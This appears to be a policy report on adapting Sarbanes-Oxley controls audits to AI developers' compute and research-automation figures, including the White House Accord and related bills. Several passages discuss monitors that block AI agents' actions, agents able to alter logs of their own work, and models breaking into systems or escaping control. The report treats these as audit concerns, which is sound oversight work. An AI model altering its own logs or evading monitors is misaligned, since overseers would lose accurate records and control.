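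LaFond and You (2010), in *The federal deposit insurance corporation improvement act, bank internal controls*, questioned whether the controls requirement was the cause. FDICIA also changed bank supervision, and regulators may have watched large banks more closely. According to a summary by HKUST (2010), a Hong Kong university, LaFond and You then examined the regulated and exempt banks separately. Loan-loss provisions did improve mainly at the regulated banks, but those banks' earnings had not become more persistent from year to year. They looked better by comparison because the exempt banks' earnings had become less persistent. The rule may have protected the regulated banks from whatever affected the exempt ones, or it may have had nothing to do with the difference.

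*The Reach and Effectiveness of FDICIA* (Dahl and Jenson, 2016) tested how well banks' published financial statements predicted downgrades in their confidential ratings from government examiners, instead of using restatements or accruals. It used 45,633 annual observations of banks from 2005 to 2015. The statements predicted downgrades better at banks subject to FDICIA's requirements for controls and audit committees, whether or not Sarbanes-Oxley also applied. The benefit of Sarbanes-Oxley alone was less apparent, and the effect of FDICIA varied over time.

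### Investor confidence and the cost of capital

Attestation could be worth its cost if investors trust attested companies more and charge them less for capital. Most empirical studies that GAO reviewed in 2013 suggested that attestation increases investors' confidence in financial reports. In a 2013 survey of 344 analysts at investment firms, more than 60% said they treated a material weakness as a sign that managers were deliberately misrepresenting the results.

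The evidence on the cost of capital is less direct. GAO cites research showing that emerging growth companies had wider bid-ask spreads, the gap between what buyers offer for a share and what sellers will accept. A wide gap can mean investors are unsure what the share is worth, though these companies' other exemptions may also widen it. GAO also asked representatives of credit rating agencies about exempt companies that buy an attestation anyway. Two said it would increase their confidence in the company's reports, while another said it might not affect the rating.

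Acquisitions provide evidence about larger companies. After buying another business, a company may temporarily leave it out of the controls audit. Accounting Today's *Investors favor Sarbanes-Oxley 404(b) audit rule, says study* describes research in which investors' reactions to these omissions suggest they value the audit. Companies that left the new business out were also more likely to misstate their accounts the following year. But managers may be more inclined to leave out a business with messy records, so the omission may be a warning sign of errors without causing them.

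This and Iliev's finding that compliance reduced small companies' market value suggest that investors want attestation more at large companies, where it costs little relative to the size of the business. In GAO's 2013 survey, few managers at companies of any size reported financial benefits to their own companies, such as easier fundraising. More said that attestation gave them confidence in other companies' reports, a benefit they don't pay for.

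### Where the evidence is strongest and weakest

Researchers know most about the effects of attestation at companies near the exemption thresholds, because they can compare these companies with similar exempt ones. Almost all established companies worth tens of billions of dollars need an attestation, so researchers have no similar exempt companies to compare them with. If the SEC adopts its 2026 proposal, many larger companies will become exempt, and researchers could follow what happens to their accounts.

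It is also difficult to separate the effect of attestation from the effects of the rest of Sarbanes-Oxley. In the same few years, Congress created the PCAOB, made executives certify their companies' reports, and strengthened audit committees. *SOX after Ten Years*, a review of research on the Act, concludes that financial reporting appears to have improved but that "research on causal attribution is weak". In *Reflections on a Decade of SOX 404(b) Audit Production and Alternatives*, Kinney, Shepardson and Martin (2013) point out that there is also little evidence about how auditors carry out internal control audits or whether cheaper alternatives would work.

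The exempt public companies in these studies still had their financial statements audited, so the studies measured what a controls audit adds to a financial statement audit. A small effect may mean only that the financial statement audit was already catching most errors. None of the studies measured the effect of a controls audit when nobody audits the figures. An AI developer would be in that situation if it hired an auditor only to examine how it records its compute and research.

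## What figures would an AI developer report, and what records lie behind them?

An auditor of an AI developer's compute and research records would first need to know which figures the developer wants them to support. Researchers and developers have begun to propose some. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes fourteen possible measures of research automation and its effects, and rates how feasible each would be for a developer to collect and how sensitive it would be to share. Some draw on records that developers already keep to pay bills and schedule work, while others depend on somebody's opinion of how much AI contributed.

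### How a developer uses its compute

The measure closest to compute allocation is the amount of compute a developer uses for each kind of activity. Chan and colleagues list seven activities and would measure the compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that chips perform.

| Activity | What the chips are doing |
|---|---|
| Pre-training | Training a new model on a very large body of text and other data |
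| Mid-training | Training it further on more carefully chosen data |
| Post-training | Training it to follow instructions, reason or use tools |
| Evaluation | Testing what a model can do and how it behaves |
| Experimentation | Trying out research ideas, often on small models |
| Internal inference | Running models for the developer's own staff, such as coding and research agents |
| External deployment | Running models for customers |

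If a developer's internal inference grows faster than its external deployment, AI systems may be doing more of the research. Comparing the two is useful because a growing company uses more compute for everything. But the split could also change if customer demand suddenly rises or a new model needs less compute for the same work.

Most of the evidence would come from the job scheduler, the software that assigns work to chips. It typically logs who submitted a job, how many chips the job used and for how long. A job that runs on 1,024 chips for ten hours uses 10,240 chip-hours. If the developer rents its chips, the cloud provider's bills provide an outside check. Chan and colleagues expect developers to track compute closely to control costs and plan ahead, since a pre-training run requires months of planning and its own reserved hardware. They rate the measure's feasibility as moderate to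 high.

The main difficulty is deciding what each job was for. Suppose an internal research agent runs small experiments overnight. The developer could class all of that compute as internal inference, class it all as experimentation, or split it between the two. Post-training is similarly hard to classify because a model often generates huge numbers of practice answers during training, and generating answers is inference. Chan and colleagues suggest that one automatic classifier could label the jobs on a cluster and another could label agent and chat logs. Each developer's engineers would write the rules for these classifiers, so two developers with identical workloads could report different splits.

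The unit also affects each activity's reported share of compute. Suppose a training job and a group of internal agents each use 10,000 chip-hours on the same type of chip, but the training job runs the chips at 40% of their maximum speed and the agents run them at 10%. Training then accounts for half of the combined chip-hours but 80% of the combined FLOP.

Chan and colleagues rate this measure as highly sensitive, because it would show competitors how much compute a developer has and how productively its researchers use it. Many leading developers stopped disclosing even their pre-training compute in 2024. Outsiders can only roughly estimate the split from what a company spends. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that developers report it to governments in confidence, perhaps for publication as an industry-wide total.

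### The capital share of research spending

If AI systems take over work from researchers, a developer should spend relatively more on compute and less on pay. Chan and colleagues propose to measure this with the capital share:

capital share = compute costs for R&D ÷ total R&D spending × 100

Total R&D spending includes labor, compute and other costs. Suppose a developer pays $10 billion for compute in a year and attributes 60% of it, or $6 billion, to R&D. It also spends $1.5 billion on researchers' pay and $500 million on other research costs. Compute then makes up $6 billion of its $8 billion in R&D spending, a capital share of 75%.

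The records are cloud bills, purchase records for chips the developer owns, and payroll. Finance staff would do most of the classifying. Chan and colleagues rate the feasibility as high because companies already track R&D spending for their budgets and taxes. They rate the sensitivity as moderate.

However, the capital share depends on the same decisions as the compute split. If finance staff at this developer attributed only half of the compute bill to R&D, the share would be 5 ÷ 7, or about 71%. The share is also an ambiguous sign of automation. Adding a $3 billion training run would raise it from 75% to 82% even if the researchers worked as before. If the price of compute fell by a third instead, the share would drop to 67%.

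### Time, opinions and permissions

How researchers spend their working hours is more direct evidence. Chan and colleagues propose software that would observe researchers' screens and use AI to sort their time into activities such as writing code, designing experiments or reviewing an AI system's output. If researchers who used to spend 40% of their time writing code now spend 10% on it, and most of the difference goes to checking agents' code, AI has probably taken over much of the programming. But the software would miss thinking done away from the screen, such as on a walk, and employees may not want their employer to watch their screens.

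A developer could also survey its researchers about how much faster AI tools make a given task, or how far the tools could replace a newly hired junior researcher. Employees may overestimate the benefit while a tool is new and underestimate it once they are used to it. In another survey, the developer could ask whether AI proposed the options for important decisions, such as launching a training run, or made recommendations that people adopted with little change. Chan and colleagues suggest adding these questions to the forms that managers already complete when they approve such a decision, which would create a record when the decision is made.

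Finally, a developer could list what its AI systems are allowed to do and how much human approval each action needs. For example, agents might be free to start small experiments but need a person's approval to change the code that serves customers. The list may not match practice, since an engineer who approves two hundred changes in an hour is probably not reading them.

The ratings in this table are from Chan and colleagues.

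| Measure | Likely records | Who classifies | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute usage | Job scheduler logs, agent logs, cloud bills | Engineers, through classifiers | Moderate to high | High |
| Capital share | Cloud bills, chip purchases, payroll | Finance staff | High | Moderate |
| Researchers' time | Time-tracking logs | AI software | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Staff views on AI and productivity | Survey answers | Researchers themselves | High | Low |
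| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Surveys, approval forms | Researchers involved in the decision | Low to moderate | High |
| AI permissions | Access settings, written policies | Teams that set the permissions | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

Feasibility here means how easily a developer could collect the data, not how accurate the result would be. Staff surveys are rated highly feasible, although they are among the least reliable of these measures.

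### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, gives figures on how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute.

The best-known figure is from the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which the company calculates using a scale from Epoch AI, a research organization that studies AI trends. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without humans. In *AI is now building AI*, Raj defines AL3 as the level where AI "collaborates", doing large parts of the work under close human direction, and AL4 as the level where it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in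 February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic based the index on about 15,000 research tasks. The company sampled them from its July work records, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels.

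Employees created the original messages and documents in the course of their work, but nearly every later step involves judgment. Someone has to decide where one task ends and another begins, and how much each category should count toward the total. The line between AL3 and AL4 matters especially because roughly 65% of the work is at AL3. A task in which a researcher gives Claude a one-paragraph request and then corrects it twice could plausibly be at either level. If a more generous grader moved a tenth of the AL3 work up to AL4, the index would rise from 26% to about 32%.

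Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges there is no standard method for measuring this share and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks. If the company used the same method for both months, borderline cases alone are unlikely to explain a rise from under 1% to 26%, so the direction of the trend is more credible than the exact percentage.

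People also disagree about whether the share of work AI does is worth measuring. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, called it a relatively useless measure because using AI changes what work a company does. For example, agents might write thousands of tests that no person would have had time to write. AI's share of the work would rise even though the researchers were still doing everything they did before.

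### Anthropic's compute and agent figures

Anthropic's compute figures are much narrower than the seven-way split. In the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, about 6% of its compute for AI R&D and about 12% of the compute for AI-driven R&D went to safety work. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) gives alignment, interpretability and evaluation as examples of safety work. Alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, and interpretability research examines how those systems work internally.

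A single week may not be typical. Suppose safety work uses 6 of 100 units of compute, and a training run using 40 units then finishes. Safety's share rises from 6% to 10% with no change in safety research. Readers can also misunderstand what the percentage is a share of. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reported that 6% to 12% of Anthropic's "computing resources" went to safety monitoring, but the company's percentages exclude the compute it uses to serve customers.

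The figures on agents come from logs. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* Automatic monitors checked more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000. Software can count blocked actions exactly, but the number depends on how strict the monitor is, so a fall could mean that agents were behaving better or that someone had loosened the rules.

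### Code, surveys and the research intern

Developers also publish the share of their code that AI writes. Chan and colleagues note that Alphabet, Google's parent company, said on its earnings call for the last quarter of 2025 that AI generated 50% of Google's new code. Anthropic gave a higher share for its own code in *When AI builds itself* in 2026. The Next Web reported that share as 80% (*Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*), and The Decoder reported it as more than 90%.

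The company's version-control system records every change to its code, so staff can count the lines, but they also need to know whether AI or a person wrote each one. Suppose an agent writes 100 lines and an engineer rewrites 20 of them before accepting the change. AI wrote 80% of the lines, but it started 100% of the changes and completed none of them without help. Chan and colleagues mention that the software company Cursor has proposed a standard for labeling AI-generated code, which could make such counts more consistent.

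Even an exact count of AI-written code is a weak measure of research automation. In a discussion on its blog, Redwood Research guessed that AI could write 90% of the code while making engineers less than twice as productive, because it lets people easily produce a lot of low-value code. The Next Web article reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. To check the claim, an outsider would need to know which tasks OpenAI considered well defined, how it estimated the time a researcher would need, and how often the system had to succeed.

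Figures from staff surveys are easy to calculate but hard to interpret. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 research staff, and the median respondent estimated that the company's Mythos Preview model increased their output about fourfold, according to gentic.news. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of AI progress would take an effect roughly ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this, guessing that progress would double if AI made researchers' labor about five times faster.

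Anthropic later gave METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, unusually wide access to its internal data. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR's list of the data it saw, including headcount, training compute, staff surveys, lines of code and spending on AI agents. Anthropic therefore already keeps many of the records that Chan and colleagues' measures would require. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' capabilities at about twice its earlier rate, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It found the surveys and interviews consistent with AI use doubling the pace, but hard to interpret.

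The public can't check most of this evidence. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to protect information that could help other developers move faster.

One of the newest published figures, perplexity, describes the models themselves. It measures how well a model predicts the next token, or piece of text, in data kept out of its training, and lower is better. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes that developers share this figure for their models. On a logarithmic scale, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI has since reached values below 0.8. A computer can calculate perplexity exactly, but thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that it covers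 only pre-training and varies with the data and with how a developer divides text into tokens. It also can't show whether people or AI systems did the research behind an improvement.

### What the law requires

The law requires developers to report very little about how they use compute. Under the European Union's AI Act, companies that provide general-purpose models must document the compute they used to train each model and give regulators the documentation on request. They do not have to document how they divide their compute among other uses. A developer could report 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a training run and leave out a larger amount that its internal research agents used.

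Chan and colleagues note that California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, requires large developers of frontier models, the most advanced kind, to describe how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use of its frontier models". Developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of that risk. They can do both without disclosing how many agents they run or how much research those agents perform. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also focuses on safety plans and incident reports.

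None of the three laws requires a developer to publish its compute split, its capital share, or the proportion of its research that AI does. Anthropic and OpenAI have released figures on these subjects voluntarily, so either company could change its method or stop publishing.

### Counted and judged figures

Most of these figures involve both counting and judgment, so the table sorts them by which matters more. A figure is largely counted if two competent people using the same records and written rules would get nearly the same number, and largely judged if they could follow the rules carefully and still disagree.

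| Figure | What staff or software can count | What someone has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| **Largely counted** | | |
| Compute usage | Chip-hours for each job | The purpose of mixed jobs |
| Capital share | Bills and pay | Which costs belong to research |
| AI's share of code | Lines in accepted changes | Who wrote lines that people and AI both edited |
| Blocked agent actions | Blocks in the monitor's log | How strict the monitor should be |
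| Perplexity | The model's prediction errors | Which text to test it on |
| **Largely judged** | | |
| Index of AI-led research | Tasks in the sample | How much AI contributed to each task |
| Researchers' time | Minutes at the screen | What the researcher was doing, and why |
| Staff surveys | Answers | How much AI helped |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Decisions and approvals | How far AI shaped each decision |
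| Automated research intern | Completed test tasks | Whether the tasks resemble an intern's work |

An auditor could compare a permission list with the settings in the developer's systems, even though the list isn't a number. It is harder to establish whether people carefully review what they approve.

Figures on compute allocation therefore come mostly from counts, while the most direct measures of research automation depend mostly on judgment. Some counts, such as the share of code AI writes, are also relevant to automation, but they are less direct evidence of whether people or AI are doing the research.

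Clear rules would settle many disagreements about counted figures. If a developer classes every experiment that an agent starts as experimentation, software can apply that rule to millions of jobs. A rule is much harder to write for a project in which a researcher had the idea, Claude designed and ran the experiments, and the researcher noticed that the first result was wrong. Even after reading every message and log, one reviewer might conclude that Claude led the project while another might credit the researcher.

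## What do current AI laws and pledges ask auditors to check?

Most current laws, bills and pledges on AI audits are about safety. They would have outsiders check whether a developer's safeguards work or whether its models can do something dangerous. Compute allocation and research automation barely appear in them. The agreement most like Section 404, a single page that President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026, covers neither.

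### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the heads of Microsoft, AMD and other companies attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign.

Each signatory made four commitments, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The table lists them beside their closest counterparts under Sarbanes-Oxley.

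| Commitment in the accord | Closest counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Run internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment, and keep models from hacking other systems | Internal control over financial reporting | Financial controls protect the accuracy of figures, while the accord's controls govern how models behave |
| Have an internal team ensure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Management's assessment under Section 404(a) | Under Section 404(a), management must publish its conclusion |
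| Work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls work | The auditor's attestation under Section 404(b) | Under Section 404(b), a registered accounting firm must follow PCAOB standards and publish an opinion |
| Have an independent committee of directors oversee this work and receive the reports | The audit committee | At a listed company, the audit committee must appoint the auditor and set its pay, but the accord leaves open who does this |

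The external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", so the result depends on what the developer intends. Suppose a lax developer designs a monitor to block 90% of its agents' attempts to break into other systems, and it blocks 92%, while a strict developer aims for 99% and achieves 97%. Only the lax developer's monitor operates as intended, even though the strict developer's blocks a larger share of attempts.

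An auditor following PCAOB standards would avoid this result by testing a control's design as well as its operation. At the software company, a revenue reconciliation that ignored differences below $5 million would fail the design test, no matter how carefully the accountant performed it. To test a monitor's design the same way, an auditor would need to know how many break-in attempts are too many, but the signatories have not agreed on a number.

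### What the accord lacks

The accord contains no criteria for judging a developer's controls. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it doesn't specify a single testing method or a common auditor, and that the companies will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The companies would therefore write the standards for their own audits. COSO's framework also came from private organizations, but the SEC accepts a framework only if the group that wrote it has circulated it for public comment.

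The companies also did not define who counts as an independent auditor. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) points out that an audit firm could help design a developer's controls and then report favorably on them. It could also agree to leave the biggest risks out of its review, and customers might mistake the narrow findings for an endorsement of the whole system. She wants auditors to disclose their commercial ties, explain their methods, and submit to independent review of their work.

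Sarbanes-Oxley addresses the same conflict of interest by barring a public company's auditor from designing the company's financial information systems or taking over its internal audit work, because the auditor would then be judging its own work. The accord does not prevent a developer from hiring one firm for both jobs.

The findings go to the committee of directors, and the companies did not promise to publish them. If the auditor found that a developer's monitor had missed a thousand break-in attempts, outsiders might learn only that an audit took place. An adverse opinion under Section 404, by contrast, is public.

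The accord also does not create an overseer like the PCAOB. According to The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*, it is not legally binding, imposes no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. A company that lied to investors or customers about an audit could still face claims under ordinary laws against deception.

MeriTalk's *Trump's AI Accord Draws Calls for Stronger Agency Resilience* reports that Trump suggested the participating companies would help police one another. In 2002, Congress abandoned a similar arrangement in which accounting firms reviewed one another's audits. AI developers may be less suited to reviewing one another than accounting firms were, because they compete directly and would be reluctant to share access to their systems.

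An auditor could do everything the accord calls for without learning how a developer divides its compute or how much of its research is done by AI. The accord names cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and models that gain access to systems in unintended ways. But some of the records needed to check these subjects would also help answer the other two questions. For example, to establish that a monitor covers every internal agent, an auditor needs a complete list of the agents that were running, and that list is also evidence about research automation.

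Auditors can use such records only if the developer keeps and shares them. Bill Wright of Everpure, which sells data storage, told MeriTalk that auditors would need to see what data a developer used to train its models, how the models changed, and what they did after release. He also recommended keeping locked copies of this data, since an attacker who alters the logs can destroy the audit trail. The same risk comes from a developer's own AI agents, which may be able to change the logs of their own work.

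### Deadlines for hiring auditors

The signatories have since agreed to some deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that they met administration officials on 3 December 2026. By 31 December, the companies are to form their internal teams, hire an external auditor and announce a process for introducing the controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and each company will aim to have its board committee review compliance.

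A developer may therefore hire its auditor a month before settling the standards. The auditor could usefully spend that month learning how the developer works. But the developer may also ask the auditor to help write the standards, and the auditor would then be applying its own advice when it judged the developer.

The White House described the auditor's job as "to monitor model safety", which differs from assessing whether the company's controls work. An outside firm that monitors the models every day is performing a control itself, so someone else would have to assess how well that control works. Similarly, the software company's auditor can't perform the monthly reconciliation and then give an opinion on it.

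The signatories acknowledged that turning the four commitments into law may eventually make sense. Trump has also created an interagency group, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal policy. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that the group must deliver a report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation on 4 October, or by around 1 February 2027.

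### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic and OpenAI had already made a separate promise to embed third-party evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer for an extended period. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to this in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged to match it.

An embedded evaluator may notice what an annual auditor would miss. Suppose a developer switches off a monitor for three weeks in March to speed up a training run. An annual auditor could still find the controls effective as of 31 December, because the developer would have had nine months to fix them. An evaluator who was there in March could notice that the monitor was off and ask who had approved switching it off.

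However, embedding an evaluator doesn't determine what they will judge or what they may publish. METR's assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic had similar limits. Because of Anthropic's redactions, readers have to rely on METR's judgment, and they have no published criteria to check it against.

Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), doubts that giving outside testers access is enough. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) quotes her as saying that such testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Section 404 has the same limitation, since an auditor's finding helps only if the company repairs its controls.

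A paper Bogen co-wrote also warns of capture, in which evaluators come to serve the companies they are supposed to check. An evaluator who depends on a developer for access, and perhaps for pay, has a reason to avoid upsetting it. The paper's other concern is "regulatory moats", rules that only established companies can afford to follow. Section 404's costs fit this pattern, since smaller companies spend a larger share of their assets on compliance.

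### Federal bills

Several bills in Congress would require some form of outside review. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed in July 2026, would require independent audits, incident reports and risk-management frameworks, with duties that vary by developer size. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the bill as setting uniform national standards. The bill would also embed outside evaluators in developers' offices, according to Broadband Breakfast, and OpenAI supports it.

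Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight will begin too late without truly independent verification and contemporaneous records, which people or software create as the work happens. These records are particularly important for research automation. A job scheduler's log still shows in December how many chips a project used in March, but a researcher may not remember by then who had the decisive idea.

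Lori Trahan, a Democrat who cosponsored the bill, is now rewriting it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that her version would also require disclosures and audits covering recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do most of the work of creating their successors. This requirement comes closer to covering research automation than anything in the accord.

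The final wording would determine what auditors check. Congress could have them check a published figure, such as the 26% of AI research that Anthropic says Claude leads. It could instead have them check whether a developer follows certain procedures, such as getting a person's approval before agents start training a new model. A developer could pass the second kind of audit even if it published a misleading percentage or none at all.

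The bill's prospects are uncertain. Obernolte has not agreed to Trahan's changes, but she may proceed without him. Democrats won both chambers in November and will take control in January, but Trump will still be president. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring sees support in both parties for binding rules on the most advanced models, but expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law hard to predict.

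Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarizes a draft bill that Anthropic has privately given members of Congress. The framework behind the bill would cover only developers that build very large models and either have more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November 2026, would have the National Security Agency (NSA) examine powerful models before release. The table compares both bills with the accord and Section 404(b).

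| | Subject of the review | Reviewer | Who receives the findings | Possible result of a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 404(b) | Controls over financial reporting | Registered accounting firm | The public | An adverse opinion |
| White House Accord | Whether safety controls operate as intended | External auditor or evaluator | A committee of directors | The company is expected to fix the problem |
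| Anthropic's draft | The developer and its models | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | The department, within 72 hours if a listed risk is imminent | In extreme cases, the department may ask a federal judge to halt the model |
| American AI Security Act | Whether a model could enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons | The NSA | The developer, as recommendations | The developer generally can't release the model until it follows the recommendations |

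Anthropic's draft would give the government a list of evaluators and early warning of the worst dangers, which the accord does not. But a model could be halted only if it posed a foreseeable risk of causing, in the near future, over 50 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in losses. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. If an evaluator found that a developer kept poor records of its research agents, the finding would be important but would not be grounds for halting a model.

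Registration also helps only if the Commerce Department can tell good evaluations from bad ones. Its officials told GAO in 2016 that they lacked the expertise to review conflict minerals audits. The department is better prepared for AI because it now has a center that tests models, but supervising other people's evaluations is a different task.

Gottheimer argues that private testing organizations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. The NSA would examine what a model can do, so a developer with excellent procedures and a dangerous model could still fail. In this respect the review is more like an audit of a company's financial figures than of its controls. The review could take 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer could release the model if the government missed the deadline.

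### State laws

Like Section 404, Illinois SB 315 provides for annual independent audits, starting in 2028. Congress could change the state's role before the first audit. Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on outside evaluation, while Trahan's version of the FRONTIER Act would override only state laws less strict than the federal one.

The original 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have let the state attorney general designate private organizations to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would have gained some protection against lawsuits over harm. This would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to choose the most lenient certifier. Much would therefore have depended on how closely the state supervised the certifiers.

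AB 1405 concerns the auditors themselves. As drafted in 2025, it would have AI auditors enroll with the state and let members of the public report an enrolled auditor's misconduct. Enrollment would make it easier to find out who is doing audits. The PCAOB goes further by regularly inspecting auditors' work, so it can find a careless audit that nobody has complained about.

### Proposals for better audits

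In its 2024 report on AI accountability, which includes the chapter on financial assurance, the NTIA urged federal agencies to work with outside experts on guidelines for AI audits and auditors, and to require independent evaluations of high-risk AI. Financial auditing developed in the same order, with accountants agreeing on principles for judging a company's figures long before Congress required auditors to test the company's internal controls.

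Auditors have begun to assemble criteria without waiting for the government. Desai describes a joint offering by the AICPA, the accountants' professional body, and AIUC, the company behind a certification for AI agents called AIUC-1. It combines a SOC 2 examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its agents. Pairing the two makes sense because a SOC 2 report alone contains no direct check on the result. But the tests show how agents behave, so they would not verify a developer's figures for how many agents it runs or how much research they do.

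In January 2026, Miles Brundage, who leads a nonprofit that promotes AI audits, and his colleagues published a more ambitious plan, *Frontier AI Auditing*. It calls for auditors to use secure access to non-public information to verify developers' safety and security claims and judge their systems and practices against standards. It defines four levels of assurance, from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous verification that could withstand deliberate deception by the developer. It suggests the lowest level as a baseline for frontier developers and the next level as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

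Stating the assurance level would help with one of Desai's complaints, that two developers could meet the same commitment through audits of very different rigor. Section 404 doesn't need a scale of levels because every auditor must reach reasonable assurance. Brundage and his colleagues' plan is also unusual because it starts from a developer's claims. If a developer cited its research automation figure as evidence that people still controlled its research, an auditor could reasonably treat the figure as a safety claim and check it.

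Other proposals concern auditors on the developer's own staff. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Jonas Schuett argues for a team that is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board. The accord's internal team must ensure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems, but nothing in the text makes the team independent of the managers who run the models. If those managers decide the team's budget and promotions, it may hesitate to tell the board that a monitor has been failing for months.

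Schuett acknowledges that senior managers can capture an internal audit team too, and that the team's work slows a company down. Still, internal auditors have an advantage over an outside firm that visits for part of the year, because they know which records look wrong, as WorldCom's internal auditors did.

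## What would a controls audit of an AI developer's records involve?

An auditor could apply the Section 404 method to an AI developer's records by starting from a published figure, identifying how it could be wrong, and testing the controls that should catch each error. The method works well for compute figures because the auditor can compare the developer's records with bills, logs and the chips themselves. It works less well for research automation, where the auditor can check that employees followed the developer's rules for rating who led a task, but may be unable to establish that a particular rating is right.

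The examples below use a hypothetical developer with 250,000 accelerators, the specialized chips used to train and run AI models. Every quarter it publishes the share of its compute that internal research agents use, measured in accelerator-hours (one chip working for one hour). It also publishes the share of its research tasks that AI leads.

### Definitions and materiality

The auditor can't start until the developer has defined each figure in writing. Suppose its compute rule counts a job as research-agent use if the job runs an agent's own model, or if an agent started the job without a person's approval. A training run that an agent proposes and a researcher approves would not count. Other rules would be just as reasonable, but software can apply this one because the developer's systems record who started and approved each job.

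For research tasks, the developer uses the "leads" level of Epoch AI's scale. Software can't apply that rule mechanically, because someone has to decide whether AI completed most of a task.

The developer also needs a materiality threshold, and nobody has set one for figures like these. The threshold should depend on what readers would do with the figure. If a government planned to inspect any developer whose agents used more than 15% of its compute, an error that turned 16% into 14% would matter more than one that turned 6% into 4%. If the auditor settled on two percentage points and the developer used 500 million accelerator-hours a quarter, 10 million misclassified hours would be material.

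### Controls over the compute share

By publishing the compute share, the developer implicitly makes four claims, adapted here from the PCAOB's assertions about accounts.

| Claim | What could go wrong | Key control | Auditor's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activity occurred | The scheduler keeps counting hours after an agent's job has crashed | Software compares logged hours with each chip's own activity readings | Repeat the comparison for a sample of jobs |
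| The record is complete | A research team rents cloud chips that never appear in the scheduler's log | Finance staff reconcile logged hours with cloud bills and the list of owned chips every month | Redo two months' reconciliations, starting from the bills and the chip list |
| The category and period are right | Agents reach their models through the service that customers use, so their hours count as customer use | Employees outside the research teams re-tag a sample of jobs every month under the written rules | Re-tag some of the same jobs without seeing the employees' answers |
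| The measurement is correct | Eight agents share a chip, and the software charges each of them for the whole chip | Software splits shared chips by use and rejects any chip with more than 24 hours in a day | Recalculate the split for a sample of shared chips |

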